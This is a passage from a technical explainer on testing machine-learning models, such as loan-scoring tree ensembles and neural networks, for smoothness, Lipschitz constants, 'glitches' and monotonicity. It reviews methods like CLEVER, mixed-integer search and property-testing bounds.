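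Switching from probabilities to log-odds can change how rough curves are relative to one another. In the loan example, the three applicants stay in the same order, but B goes from 12.5 times as rough as C to about 24 times. In other cases, the order can reverse. Suppose one applicant's score goes from 0.01 to 0.03 and back to 0.01 over three incomes, and another's goes from 0.45 to 0.50 and back to 0.45. The second differences are −0.04 and −0.10 in probability, so the second applicant's curve is rougher. In log-odds they are −2.24 and −0.40, so the first applicant's curve is rougher. Logistic regression, the traditional model for credit scoring, gives straight lines in log-odds and S-shaped curves in probability, so a lender who regards it as the standard of smoothness should test in log-odds.

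The units of the feature matter too. B's steepest slope is 0.028 per thousand dollars, or 0.000028 per dollar, and switching from thousands of dollars to dollars divides R by a billion. Fixed limits are therefore risky. A software library from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, warns that a curve is probably not smooth when steps in its derivatives exceed default limits of 3.0 and 150. Those limits can only suit curves whose axes have roughly the scale the programmers had in mind.

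With several features, the Lipschitz constant also depends on how the tester measures distance between two cases. Suppose a score rises everywhere by 0.012 per thousand dollars of income and by 0.030 per year in the job. With straight-line distance, the Lipschitz constant is √(0.012² + 0.030²) = 0.032. If distance means the largest change in any single feature, the constant is 0.042, because both features can then change by a full unit at once. Measuring time in the job in months reduces the straight-line figure to 0.012 and makes income look like almost the only feature that matters. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation or its range in the data, but the tester should report which scaling was used because it is still a choice.

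Grid spacing is probably the easiest of these choices to overlook. Suppose a single tree split causes B's whole jump of 0.28. If we ignore the small changes elsewhere on B's curve, a finer grid affects each of three measures differently. The last row estimates R by dividing the sum of squared second differences by the cube of the grid spacing.

| Grid spacing | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
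| Steepest measured slope, per thousand dollars | 0.028 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| Giskard's S(y) | 0.031 | 0.0027 | 0.00026 |
| Estimate of R | 0.00016 | 0.16 | 160 |

Each time the grid becomes ten times finer, the measured slope grows tenfold, because the same jump happens over a tenth of the distance. The estimate of R grows a thousandfold. Giskard's score, S(y), shrinks by a factor of about ten, because it averages the same two large second differences over more grid points. On a smooth curve, it would shrink by a factor of about 10,000. The ratio for B against a smooth reference curve therefore becomes about a thousand times larger, which is enough to turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure.

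A tester can find out what kind of rise B's curve contains by making the grid finer and checking how the measured slope changes. If a neural network spreads the 0.28 evenly over the ten thousand dollars, the slope stays at 0.028 per thousand dollars however fine the grid is. If the whole rise happens within 500 dollars, the slope grows at first and then levels off at 0.56. If the slope keeps growing until the grid spacing reaches the smallest difference that income can have in practice, the curve effectively has a jump.

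A more direct approach is to report the largest change in output over a distance h, for several values of h:

ω(h) = max over v of |f(v + h, r) − f(v, r)|

The modulus of continuity, ω(h), is the largest change in a model's output between any two inputs at most h apart. If a tree split raises the score by 0.28, ω(h) is at least 0.28 however small h is. If the same rise is spread evenly over 10,000 dollars, ω(h) is 0.028 at a distance of 1,000 dollars and 0.0028 at 100 dollars. A lender can understand the result when it is put as "a difference of 100 dollars never changed a tested score by more than 0.003". The measure doesn't show whether a large jump is a fault or a proper response to a legal threshold.

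If a tester fixes the number of grid points instead of their spacing, the spacing depends on the range the grid covers. Fifty points spread evenly from $20,000 to $80,000 are about $1,200 apart. If the dataset includes one applicant who earns $2 million and the grid extends to that income, the points are about $40,000 apart, and B's whole curve spans only two or three of them.

### Estimating the steepest slope from samples

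The Lipschitz constant converts a margin into a safe distance. Applicant A scores 0.58 at 80 thousand dollars, which is 0.08 above a cut-off of 0.50. The steepest slope in A's row is 0.012 per thousand dollars. If that is A's true Lipschitz constant, A's income can fall by 0.08/0.012 = 6.7 thousand dollars without rejection. The real distance is about 12.9 thousand if the curve is straight between grid points, so the guarantee is conservative but correct. An estimate of L that is too low gives a false guarantee. A tester who had queried only 70 and 80 thousand dollars would have found a slope of 0.006 and calculated a safe distance of 13.3 thousand, which is too far.

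Sampling tends to underestimate L. L must be at least as large as the steepest slope a tester measures, but the function may be steeper between samples. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that, for noisy functions, data can support a lower confidence bound on L but not an upper one, unless they cover every possible input. It proves that the lower bound approaches the true value as data accumulate, and suggests using it as an estimate. Lowering the confidence level makes the estimate more likely to exceed the true L, which is the closest this method gets to an upper bound.

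Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, offers a way to extrapolate. If slopes were spread evenly between 0 and L, the largest of nine random slopes would average 0.9 L, and a tester could correct for the shortfall by dividing by 0.9. The real spread is unknown. But under fairly general conditions the largest values from big samples follow one of three families of distributions, and the one called reverse Weibull has a finite upper end:

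G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

Here a is the upper end of the distribution, b its spread and c its shape. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how to use the distribution, following a method that Wood and colleagues developed. The tester draws n pairs of points, records the steepest slope among them, repeats this m times, fits the distribution to the m maximums and takes a as the estimate of L. The fitted a lies close above the maximums if they cluster just below some value, and further away if they are spread out.

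This method needs only queries, but it becomes unreliable when there are many features, because a pair of points gives the slope in only one direction. With d features, a random direction captures only about 1/√d of the steepest slope, which is roughly a third for 10 features and 1/28 for the 784 pixels of a small image. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating L gets harder for any function as the number of inputs grows.

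Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by sampling gradients, which contain the slopes in all directions. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image has to change before a network's answer could change. Around each image they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points, computed the size of the gradient at each point, kept the largest value in each batch and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maximums. The distribution fitted well in nearly every case. The score is the network's margin (the gap between its scores for its chosen answer and for a rival) divided by the fitted distribution's upper limit.

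Weng and colleagues checked the scores against attacks, which search for a small change to an image that makes the network switch its answer. The safe distance can be no longer than the change made by a successful attack. For one network that reads handwritten digits, the attack succeeded at an average distance of 2.4. CLEVER estimated the safe distance at 1.3, which is consistent with the attack, while the method based on pairs of points estimated it at 9.9. CLEVER's score was longer than a successful attack for at most 4% of images on two large image networks, and for up to 25% on a third, Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the differences on Inception-v3 were fairly small, but those scores still overstate the safe distance.

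Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and built a counterexample. It rounds each input up to the nearest of a set of levels before passing it to an ordinary, fragile network:

h(x) = ceil(cx)/c, where c is the number of levels per unit

The combined function is a staircase, so its gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore treats the function as constant and rates the network as extremely robust, although rounding has not made it more robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a very steep ramp, which makes the constant finite but barely improves CLEVER's estimate. With one input and ramps that take up a millionth of the range, all 512,000 of CLEVER's samples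 would miss every ramp about 60% of the time. Rounding inside a computer can accidentally have the same effect, and users can't tell from the score when this has happened.

A tree ensemble is a step function by construction, because its output is constant between split thresholds and can jump at them. If a tester applied CLEVER to the lender's boosted trees, every sampled gradient would be zero, so the estimated Lipschitz constant would also be zero, when the true one is infinite.

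Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that a tester who knows about the staircase can ignore it when computing gradients, because rounding barely changes the input. They tested this on a large image network with two kinds of rounding applied to its input. The average CLEVER score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 and 0.115 with it, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. This answers the objection for a developer who can see inside the model. But they also state that CLEVER is meant only for such users, and that estimating gradients from queries runs into the same problem Goodfellow described. Their fix also wouldn't help with a tree ensemble, because the steps are the model itself and ignoring them would leave nothing to test.

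### Comparing the estimates with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, measured the accuracy of such estimates by computing the true constant for some small networks. Each unit in a ReLU network either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function with a single gradient. They expressed the search for the steepest gradient over all achievable on-off patterns as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solved it with a standard solver. They tested networks with three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units, some trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and others on synthetic data with 10 features. The errors of several other methods were as follows.

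| Method | What it gives | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient in a random sample | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | +39% |
| Product of the layers' own constants | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

The sample maximum underestimated the true steepness by a third or more. On the digits, extrapolation recovered very little of the shortfall, and a constant that is 37% too low makes the safe distance about 59% too long. On the synthetic data CLEVER erred in the other direction, so a tester can't know which way to correct a score. Jordan and Dimakis also found that the errors grew during training, which matters because people test trained models. These networks are tiny, and the errors on large ones could be smaller or larger, but the results don't justify treating a CLEVER score as a guarantee.

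The proven upper bounds are safe but can be many times too high. Wang and colleagues explain that many of them are calculated as if each unit could be on or off independently of the others, so they include combinations that no input can produce.

Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P equals NP. Wang and colleagues studied the looser bound that treats units as independent, for two-layer networks and with distance measured as the largest change in any input. They showed that even this bound is hard to approximate arbitrarily closely, although a fast algorithm can get within a factor of 1.8.

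*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the available methods and finds that CLEVER works on large networks and often gives close estimates, but doesn't certify them. The exact methods and the tighter upper bounds need far more computation and usually require details of the network's design. All the surveyed methods use the model's gradients or weights, which a tester of a black-box model doesn't have. The tester can approximate a gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes 21 queries per point for a model with 20 features, but the result depends on the step size. Queries can therefore prove that a model is at least as steep as a measured slope, but not that it is no steeper, unless the tester makes further assumptions about the model.

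## Oscillations within small input ranges

Applicant A's score falls from 0.35 to 0.33 as income rises from $40,000 to $50,000, then climbs to 0.45 at $60,000. A monotonicity test counts only the fall, and a roughness score combines the dip with every other bend in the curve. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* treats the fall and recovery as a single fault called a glitch.

The paper's motivation is that tests for monotonicity and smoothness both flag a lot of reasonable behaviour. Any lender with a cut-off gives different decisions to nearly identical applicants just above and just below it. Many real relationships also change direction, such as the one between body weight and the risk of death. It is harder to think of a good reason for a score to drop and recover as income rises by a few thousand dollars.

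### Three points and a magnitude

A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature, with values v⁻ < v < v⁺. The middle output is either lower than both outer ones, which makes a canyon, or higher than both, which makes a hill. The magnitude of the glitch is

min( |f(v, r) − f(v⁻, r)|, |f(v, r) − f(v⁺, r)| ) / (v⁺ − v⁻)

For applicant A at 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars, the dip's magnitude is min(0.02, 0.12)/20 = 0.001 per thousand dollars. Only the smaller change counts, so the magnitude would be the same if the score recovered to 0.90. If the dip spanned 2 thousand dollars instead of 20, its magnitude would be ten times as large.

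B has no glitch. C has a hill at the same three incomes (0.55, 0.57, 0.50), also with a magnitude of 0.001. A and C therefore score equally badly on this measure, although C falls by 0.20 over the whole range and A rises by 0.38.

In a tree ensemble, a glitch needs one threshold between v⁻ and v and another between v and v⁺. In the earlier two-tree example, the score rises by 0.20 at 35 thousand dollars and falls by 0.05 at 55 thousand. The outer points of this hill must be more than 20 thousand dollars apart, so its magnitude stays just under 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Unlike the measured slope at a jump, the magnitude of a glitch settles once the grid is finer than the gap between the thresholds. The paper places the two thresholds in different trees, but a single tree that splits twice on income could also produce A's dip.

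### How glitches relate to monotonicity and steepness

A monotone model has no glitches, because its output can't move both ways along one feature. But a model without glitches isn't necessarily monotone. Each of its response curves is monotone, but a curve may run in the wrong direction, and the direction may differ from one applicant to the next. If C's small rise between 40 and 50 thousand dollars were a flat stretch, for example, C's curve would have no glitch and would still fall by 0.20. A tester who ignores glitches below a minimum magnitude will miss even more. A score that falls by 0.02 over 30 thousand dollars and recovers over the next 30 thousand has a magnitude of only 0.0003.

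The magnitude of a glitch is also at most half the Lipschitz constant L, the steepest slope of the function. Suppose the outer points are a distance d apart and the middle point is a fraction λ of the way across. The output can change by at most Lλd on one side and L(1 − λ)d on the other. The smaller of these two bounds is largest at the midpoint, where both equal Ld/2. Dividing by d gives L/2. A V-shaped curve with equally steep sides reaches this limit.

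A small L therefore rules out large glitches, but a function with a large L may have none. Applicant B's curve is the steepest of the three but has no glitch. The paper gives the example of eˣ, which keeps getting steeper as x increases but never decreases. For a tree ensemble with any jump, L is infinite and the bound is useless, so a tester has to look for glitches directly.

### Searching the trees

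Checking a suspected glitch takes three runs of the model, but finding one can be hard. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* proves that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even if no tree is more than four levels deep. A fast general method therefore probably doesn't exist, as with exact Lipschitz constants.

The proof converts a 3-SAT problem into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a is false, or b is true, or c is false". For each clause, the proof builds two trees that share an extra control feature. If the clause is satisfied, one tree outputs 1 when the control is low and the other outputs 1 when it is high. In the middle range, every tree outputs 0. As the control rises, the ensemble's total therefore drops from the number of satisfied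 clauses to zero and then returns to that number. With m clauses, the glitch is m deep only if one choice of values satisfies them all, so a fast way to decide whether a glitch that deep exists would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, proved that a related problem, determining whether changing a chosen feature can ever flip a decision, is NP-hard even for trees with a single split. In these models, each feature contributes to the raw score independently of the others, so one response curve is enough to reveal any glitch in that score. The hard part is finding values of the other features that bring the score close enough to the cut-off for the decision to flip.

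Vikriti, the search tool in the glitch paper, encodes the problem as a mixed-integer program. The program has a binary variable for each threshold and a variable for each leaf that records whether the input lands there. It contains three copies of these variables, one for each point of the glitch, and requires the three inputs to agree on every feature except one. Building the program requires every threshold and leaf value, so a tester who can only query the model can't use it. That tester can still check sampled ICE curves for glitches, but can't rule them out this way.

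The program also requires the middle input to get a different decision from the outer two. It would find A's dip with a cut-off of 0.34 but not with one of 0.50, because all three scores would then mean rejection. When Vikriti finds nothing in a feature, there may still be smaller oscillations that never change a decision.

The paper reports results for 15 models that have between 4 and 1,000 trees, with features scaled to run from 0 to 1. Every model had a glitch with a magnitude above 0.001 in at least one feature. A bankruptcy model had them in all 16 features, and a model of defects in steel plates had them in 19 of 21. But 0.001 is a very low threshold. If incomes from $20,000 to $80,000 are scaled in the same way, A's modest dip has a magnitude of 0.06 in probability and 0.27 in log-odds.

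Ten of the 15 searches for a model's largest glitch finished within the 5,000-second limit, taking between 0.013 seconds, for a model with four trees, and 74 minutes, for the steel model. For the other five, the reported figure is the largest glitch found by then. The steel model's largest glitch had a magnitude of 2.66, and no other model's exceeded 0.26. Finding any glitch above 0.001 was much quicker, taking less than eight minutes for all but one model. A second type of solver, which works on logical formulas, was far slower, averaging 19 minutes per feature on a diabetes model with 20 trees, against 0.78 seconds for the mixed-integer program.

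It can be much easier to prove that a model is monotone in a feature, which also rules out glitches in that feature. A sum of trees never falls as the feature increases if none of its trees does, so a tester with access to the trees can check them one at a time. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, did this for 100 trees in 0.6 seconds, while a direct check of the whole ensemble took 480 seconds. A fall in one tree doesn't prove that the ensemble is non-monotone, because rises in other trees may cancel it.

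### Comparing glitches with the training labels

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* argues that a glitch usually signals an error. Its main evidence comes from ten public classifiers, including a 60-tree, 22-feature model trained on the standard ijcnn1 dataset. For comparison, the study includes a search for robustness violations, test points where a small change in the input flips the decision.

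The study sorted these violations by the training data nearby. A violation was anticipated if the neighbourhood contained training points with different labels, since a decision boundary could be expected there. It was unanticipated if the neighbourhood contained at least two training points, all with the same label, and inconclusive if there were too few points to compare. In the neighbourhoods of 2,200 test points, the ijcnn1 classifier had 258 violations: 35 anticipated, 137 unanticipated and 86 inconclusive. The table gives these figures beside those for four of the other models. "Robust" marks versions trained to resist small input changes.

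| Model | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1, robust | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| ijcnn1, ordinary | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 |
| Diabetes, robust | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Web spam, robust | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |
| Web spam, ordinary | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 |

Across all ten models, about 80% of the 5,440 robustness violations were anticipated, which supports the paper's view that most flips are ordinary decision boundaries. Without the two largest models, however, the share drops to 53%. The same search found only 177 glitches, but glitches would be rarer in any case because they have to meet more conditions. The study classified only the robustness violations as anticipated or unanticipated, so it doesn't show what share of the glitches were errors. If the unanticipated flips are errors, looking for glitches can miss many of them. The robust web-spam model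 had 333 unanticipated flips and no glitches.

Monotonicity tests flagged far more than the glitch search did. The violation rates given earlier for ten tree ensembles come from these same models. Robust training didn't reliably lower the rates. The robust diabetes model had a lower rate than the ordinary one (22% versus 35%), but the robust web-spam model had a higher rate (15% versus 6%). According to the paper, manual inspection showed that many of these violations matched the training data. At least one glitch did too. The paper plots two glitches for the ijcnn1 classifier, and near one of them the training labels also switch back and forth.

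The comparison is also limited because two training points with the same label are weak evidence that everything between them should have that label. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood, since a larger one is more likely to contain both labels. For the robust breast-cancer model in this study, the radius was 0.278 on features that run from 0 to 1, and 190 of the model's 200 violations were anticipated. The radius for the ijcnn1 models was 0.004. Mixed labels show only that a nearby boundary is plausible, not that the model's boundary is in the right place or that its prediction should switch back.

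### A glitch that no patient could have

The paper's other case study is a breast-cancer model that estimates the chance that a lump is malignant from 22 measurements of cell images. One measurement, mean concave points, describes how indented the cells' outlines are, and more indentation usually means a higher risk. With the other 21 measurements fixed, the predicted risk falls from 0.80 to 0.29 as mean concave points increases from 0.0507 to 0.0526, then rises to 0.71 at 0.0539. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this swing was an anomaly.

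The fixed measurements, however, can't belong to a real patient. One of them is a standard error of −0.6, and standard errors are never negative. This alone may not matter, since a tree only compares values with thresholds, and a small positive value would probably give the same output. But the "worst" cell area, the average of the three largest, is 654, which is impossible when the average over all the cells is 699. The oncologists' judgement is good evidence that the risk of cancer doesn't swing like this. The swing could affect a patient only if some possible set of measurements also produces it.

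The example also raises doubts about the search results. For a model built from the same data, the largest glitch the search found has a magnitude of 0.1. The glitch in the case study must have a magnitude of at least 0.42 on that scale, because two scaled values can't be more than 1 apart. The search may have missed the larger glitch because it was one of the five that ran out of time, or the two figures may be based on different models or scales.

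Varshney and colleagues, including two who also wrote the glitch paper, later addressed the problem of unrealistic inputs. They consider a flipped decision far from the data only weak evidence of a fault. Their method prefers common feature values and avoids regions that contain no data, which cut the average distance to the data from 0.57 to 0.17. For an income model, the ordinary search for a decision that depends on sex produced an 86-year-old who works 99 hours a week without pay. The improved search produced a 46-year-old who works 50 hours a week, though the record still contradicted itself by listing a doctorate with the education code for a bachelor's degree. These searches looked for pairs of inputs, but the same restrictions should work for glitches.

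### Gaps in the data and real reversals

The glitch paper conjectures that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but doesn't test this. Kumar gives the same explanation for a wider dip in a model of how earthquakes make the ground slide sideways. The model was trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Its predicted log-odds of sliding fell by 0.15 as shaking increased from 0.42 to 0.52 g (g is the acceleration of gravity), although stronger shaking should not make sliding less likely.

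Kumar's accuracy figures suggest that scarce data doesn't fully explain the reversals. In a second type of model, forcing the prediction to rise with shaking lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 70.5%. If the reversals occurred only where data was scarce, removing them would barely have changed accuracy on test sites from the same earthquake. They probably fit real patterns in the Christchurch data, perhaps because the strength of shaking also indicates a site's location. A comparison with the training labels could then class the reversals as anticipated, even though they are physically wrong.

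Sometimes the reversal reflects a real pattern in the data. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that hospital patients' risk of death rises once their blood sodium exceeds 145 units, then starts to fall at 150. Patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145. The pattern appeared in three datasets that together span three decades of intensive care at one hospital. They attribute it to treatment, because doctors give more water and electrolytes from about 150. A model that reproduces this rise and fall predicts deaths correctly, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat might withhold care from the patients who need it most.

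## What a limited number of queries can show

A single violation proves that a model isn't monotone. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence that it is, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many input pairs the tester tried and how the tester chose them.

### When random tests find nothing

Suppose a tester draws N independent random pairs and finds none in the wrong order. If a share p of all such pairs are violations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

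p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If a tester finds no violations in n randomly drawn pairs of inputs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n, where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. After 1,000 pairs without a violation, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. To have a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects one pair in 10,000, they need about 30,000 pairs, or 60,000 queries. If 5 of 1,000 pairs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the violation rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

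This bound holds for any model, however irregular it is and however many features it has, as long as the tests are independent. If a tester queries 50 incomes for each of 100 applicants, that gives 122,500 pairs, but pairs on the same applicant's curve share all their other features. Only the 100 applicants are independent, so if no curve falls, the bound is that at most 3% of applicants have a curve that falls between points on that grid. A tester who checks 20 features and wants all 20 bounds to hold at once needs a bound of about 6/N for each. A developer who repairs the violations and then retests on the same pairs gets no bound.

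The bound also applies only to the distribution that the pairs came from. For example, Applicant A's dip is one violation among all 21 pairs of incomes (5%), but one among the six pairs of neighbouring incomes (17%).

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, from October 2026, shows how large this effect can be. Its models score borrowers using 24 successive readings of their exposure, such as the share of a credit limit in use, and the score should never fall when any reading rises. In one of its simulated datasets, risk depends on the highest reading. The table gives violation rates on that dataset for recurrent networks (which process the readings in order) trained with and without a penalty for violations.

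| How the study chose pairs | Pairs per training run | Ordinary | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random increases | 2,500 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| One reading raised at a time | 7,200 | 39.3% | 34.3% |
| Structured changes, such as raising the peak | about 3,000 | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| Search for the worst increase | 150 | 40.7% | 30.7% |

A tester who used only random increases would have underestimated the other rates by a factor of about four, possibly because a random increase can raise many readings at once, and some may raise the score enough to hide falls caused by others. On a second dataset, where risk depends on how far the highest reading exceeds a threshold, the gap was much smaller, with rates of 40.5% for random increases and 62.7% for the search. A tester therefore can't convert one kind of rate into another. Any overall rate also depends on the mix of pairs, and here more than half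 come from raising one reading at a time.

The search for the worst increase follows the network's gradient, so it needs more than ordinary queries, and the study couldn't apply it to tree ensembles. Other methods can search for violations with queries alone.

### Searching for counterexamples

Sharma and Wehrheim approximate the black-box model with a readable one, a decision tree, and look for monotonicity violations in the tree. They query the model on a set of inputs, about 90% random and the rest from the training data, and fit the tree to the answers. They then translate the tree into logical formulas for a pair of inputs, add the condition that the pair violates monotonicity, and give the result to the solver Z3, which finds a violating pair if the tree has one.

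That pair is only a candidate violation because the tree is an imperfect copy of the model. To get more candidates, the method either forbids the solver from reusing a feature value or reverses one of the conditions on the pair's path through the tree. It then runs the real model on all the candidates and stops if one is a violation. Otherwise, it adds the model's outputs wherever the tree was wrong, refits the tree and tries again, up to about 1,000 candidates. The method raises no false alarms because it reports only violations confirmed by running the real model.

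The directed search found violations of monotonicity in 68 of 90 classifiers, which were built by training nine algorithms on ten datasets. Random testing that spreads its pairs widely found violations in 58, and a standard tool for property-based testing of software, which also generates random cases, found them in 42. The directed search also took less time on every model. The 68 included two models from LightGBM, a boosting program that had been set to enforce monotonicity but evidently hadn't quite done so. Neither random method found those violations.

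The search found no violation in nine models where at least one random method did, so at least 77 of the 90 models weren't monotone. All nine came from two datasets on which the classifiers were inaccurate, and Sharma and Wehrheim suspect that the trees copied these classifiers poorly. For seven of the 90 models, the first tree was already monotone and the search stopped at once, which is little evidence about whether the real model is monotone.

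The count of 77 probably overstates how erratic the models were. Eight of the ten logistic regressions failed, although the probability predicted by a two-class logistic regression can only rise or only fall as a feature increases. Those that failed had learned the opposite direction to the one Sharma and Wehrheim assumed, and they chose the directions partly on their own judgement.

Inouye and colleagues found the neural network's reversals in the German loan data by searching for the worst response curve. They score each curve by its distance from the nearest curve with the desired property, which they find by isotonic regression for monotonicity and by a similar constrained fit for a limit on steepness. The search can also change several features together. It starts with the single feature that has the worst curve, then tries mixing in other features, two at a time and in different proportions,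 and keeps the mixture with the worst score.

On a random forest, this search found a curve with a score of 0.0016, while the best of 10,000 random curves reached 0.0007. On artificial models whose worst direction was known in advance, it found that direction in 97% to 100% of cases. But a lender should be careful with mixed directions. If income and debt rise together, the model's score may reasonably rise and then fall without violating a requirement that it be monotonic in income alone.

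Neither search supports a 3/N bound on the violation rate, because the inputs aren't a random sample. If a thousand candidates produce no violation, that shows only that one search strategy didn't find one in a thousand attempts.

*Responsiveness Verification* keeps the random sampling but restricts it to changes that a particular person could experience. The tester describes which changes are possible, and the method draws random inputs x′ that the person could reach from their current input x. Responsiveness is the probability that such a change leads to one of a chosen set of outputs:

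ρ(x) = P( f(x′) is in the chosen set )

A lender could sample only changes that raise an applicant's income and let ρ be the probability that such a change lowers the score. If the score should never fall as income rises, ρ should be zero. If none of 300 random changes lowers the score, then with 95% confidence ρ is below 1% for that applicant.

When features are tied together, as income is to the ratio of loan to income, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) changes them jointly when sampling. This avoids much of the problem of impossible applicants. According to *Statistical Inference for Responsiveness Verification*, testers can reuse the same sampled inputs for many models, since what a person can change doesn't depend on the model. But *Feature Responsiveness Scores* draws uniformly from all the changes an applicant could make, so a raise of 2,000 dollars is no more likely to be drawn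 than one of 200,000, and the sample could easily miss a dip in the model's output just above the applicant's current income.

### Telling monotone functions from those far from monotone

In property testing, theoretical computer scientists study how many queries it takes to tell a monotone function from one that is far from monotone. Black and colleagues define a function's distance from monotone as the smallest share of inputs whose outputs must change to make it monotone. The tester picks a threshold ε, such as 1%. A valid algorithm must accept any monotone function and reject any function at distance ε or more, with probability at least 2/3 in each case. It may give either answer for functions in between. Repeating the algorithm and taking a majority vote can make errors as rare as needed.

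The simplest algorithm, the edge tester, applies to functions of n yes-or-no features and checks random pairs of inputs that differ in a single feature. The earlier example, f(x) = 1 − x₁, is a hard case for it. There are n·2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ in a single feature, and only the 2ⁿ⁻¹ that differ in the first feature are violations, so the violation rate is 1/n.

The distance is 1/2 however many features there are. The violating pairs don't overlap and together contain all 2ⁿ inputs, and at least one output in each pair has to change, so the distance is at least 1/2. Changing every output of 0 to 1 is enough, so it is exactly 1/2, the maximum for a function with yes-or-no outputs. Yet with 1,000 features, only one pair in 1,000 violates monotonicity, and the tester needs about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

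Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, proved that if a function of n binary features is at distance ε from monotone, at least a fraction ε/n of the pairs that differ in one feature are in the wrong order. Such a function must have at least ε·2ⁿ/2 violating pairs that share no inputs, though the two inputs in a pair may differ in many features. The proof matches each of these pairs to a different violating pair that differs in only one feature.

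Their result bounds a model's distance from monotonicity by n times its violation rate, where n is the number of features. If N tested pairs contain no violations, then with 95% confidence the violation rate is below 3/N and the distance is below 3n/N. For a model with 20 yes-or-no features, 6,000 such pairs put the violation rate below 0.05% and the distance below 1%.

Changing many features at once can be faster. If a tester starts from a random input and switches each 0 to a 1 with probability one half, a quarter of the resulting pairs violate monotonicity for 1 − x₁, regardless of n. But large changes work poorly for some functions. About 95% of inputs have between n/2 − √n and n/2 + √n ones. Suppose a function equals 1 − x₁ inside this band, 0 below it and 1 above it. A pair can violate monotonicity only if both inputs lie in the band, so they can differ in at most 2√n features. The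 chance that the first feature is among them is at most about 2/√n, so the tester needs a number of pairs proportional to √n.

Khot, Minzer and Safra showed that about √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to test monotonicity for any function with yes-or-no outputs. *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) proves that hardly any improvement is possible. For any constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The best previous lower bound for such algorithms was about n^(1/3).

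Their proof divides the band into a very large number of cells. The monotone functions are constant within each cell, while the others depend on one secret feature, rising with it in some cells and falling in the rest. An algorithm can't tell the two kinds apart until it has queried two inputs that lie in the same cell and differ in the secret feature. Changing more than about √n features usually moves an input out of its cell, so each query can rule out only about √n of the n candidates for the secret feature. An algorithm could defeat earlier versions of this construction by learning which features it could change without leaving the cell. The new version prevents that by nesting cells within cells and using the same secret feature everywhere.

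The square-root algorithm is of limited use to a lender. Ignoring constants, √n/ε² is smaller than the edge tester's n/ε only when n is above 1/ε², which at a distance of 1% means more than 10,000 features. The algorithm also works only for models with yes-or-no outputs. If the model returns scores with many possible values, the number of queries has to grow in proportion to n, and the edge tester is about as good as any method can be.

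All these results assume that every combination of features is equally likely, which is never true of real applicants. If the distance counts only inputs that occur in practice, and their distribution is unknown, testing monotonicity takes a number of queries that grows exponentially with n. Checking whether the inputs are uniform also takes exponentially many samples. In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) therefore allow the algorithm to abstain when it detects that its assumption has failed, which they call distribution-robust testing. This removes nearly all the extra work for some simple properties, but they prove that the number of queries needed for monotonicity still grows at least as fast as 2 raised to a multiple of n^(1/4).

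The 3/N bound on the violation rate works for real applicants without any assumption about their distribution, provided the tester can sample them. Only the step from a low violation rate to a small distance requires so many queries, and a lender who has promised that higher incomes won't lower scores probably cares more about the rate.

### Using a limit on the slope

Most features have more than two values, and a limited number of comparisons between neighbouring levels can miss a large violation of monotonicity. Suppose income has 1,024 levels, and the score rises steadily over the lower 512, drops back to its starting value, and rises again over the upper 512. Only one of the 1,023 neighbouring pairs is in the wrong order, although about half the scores would have to change to make the curve monotone. Among pairs 256 levels apart, one in three is in the wrong order.

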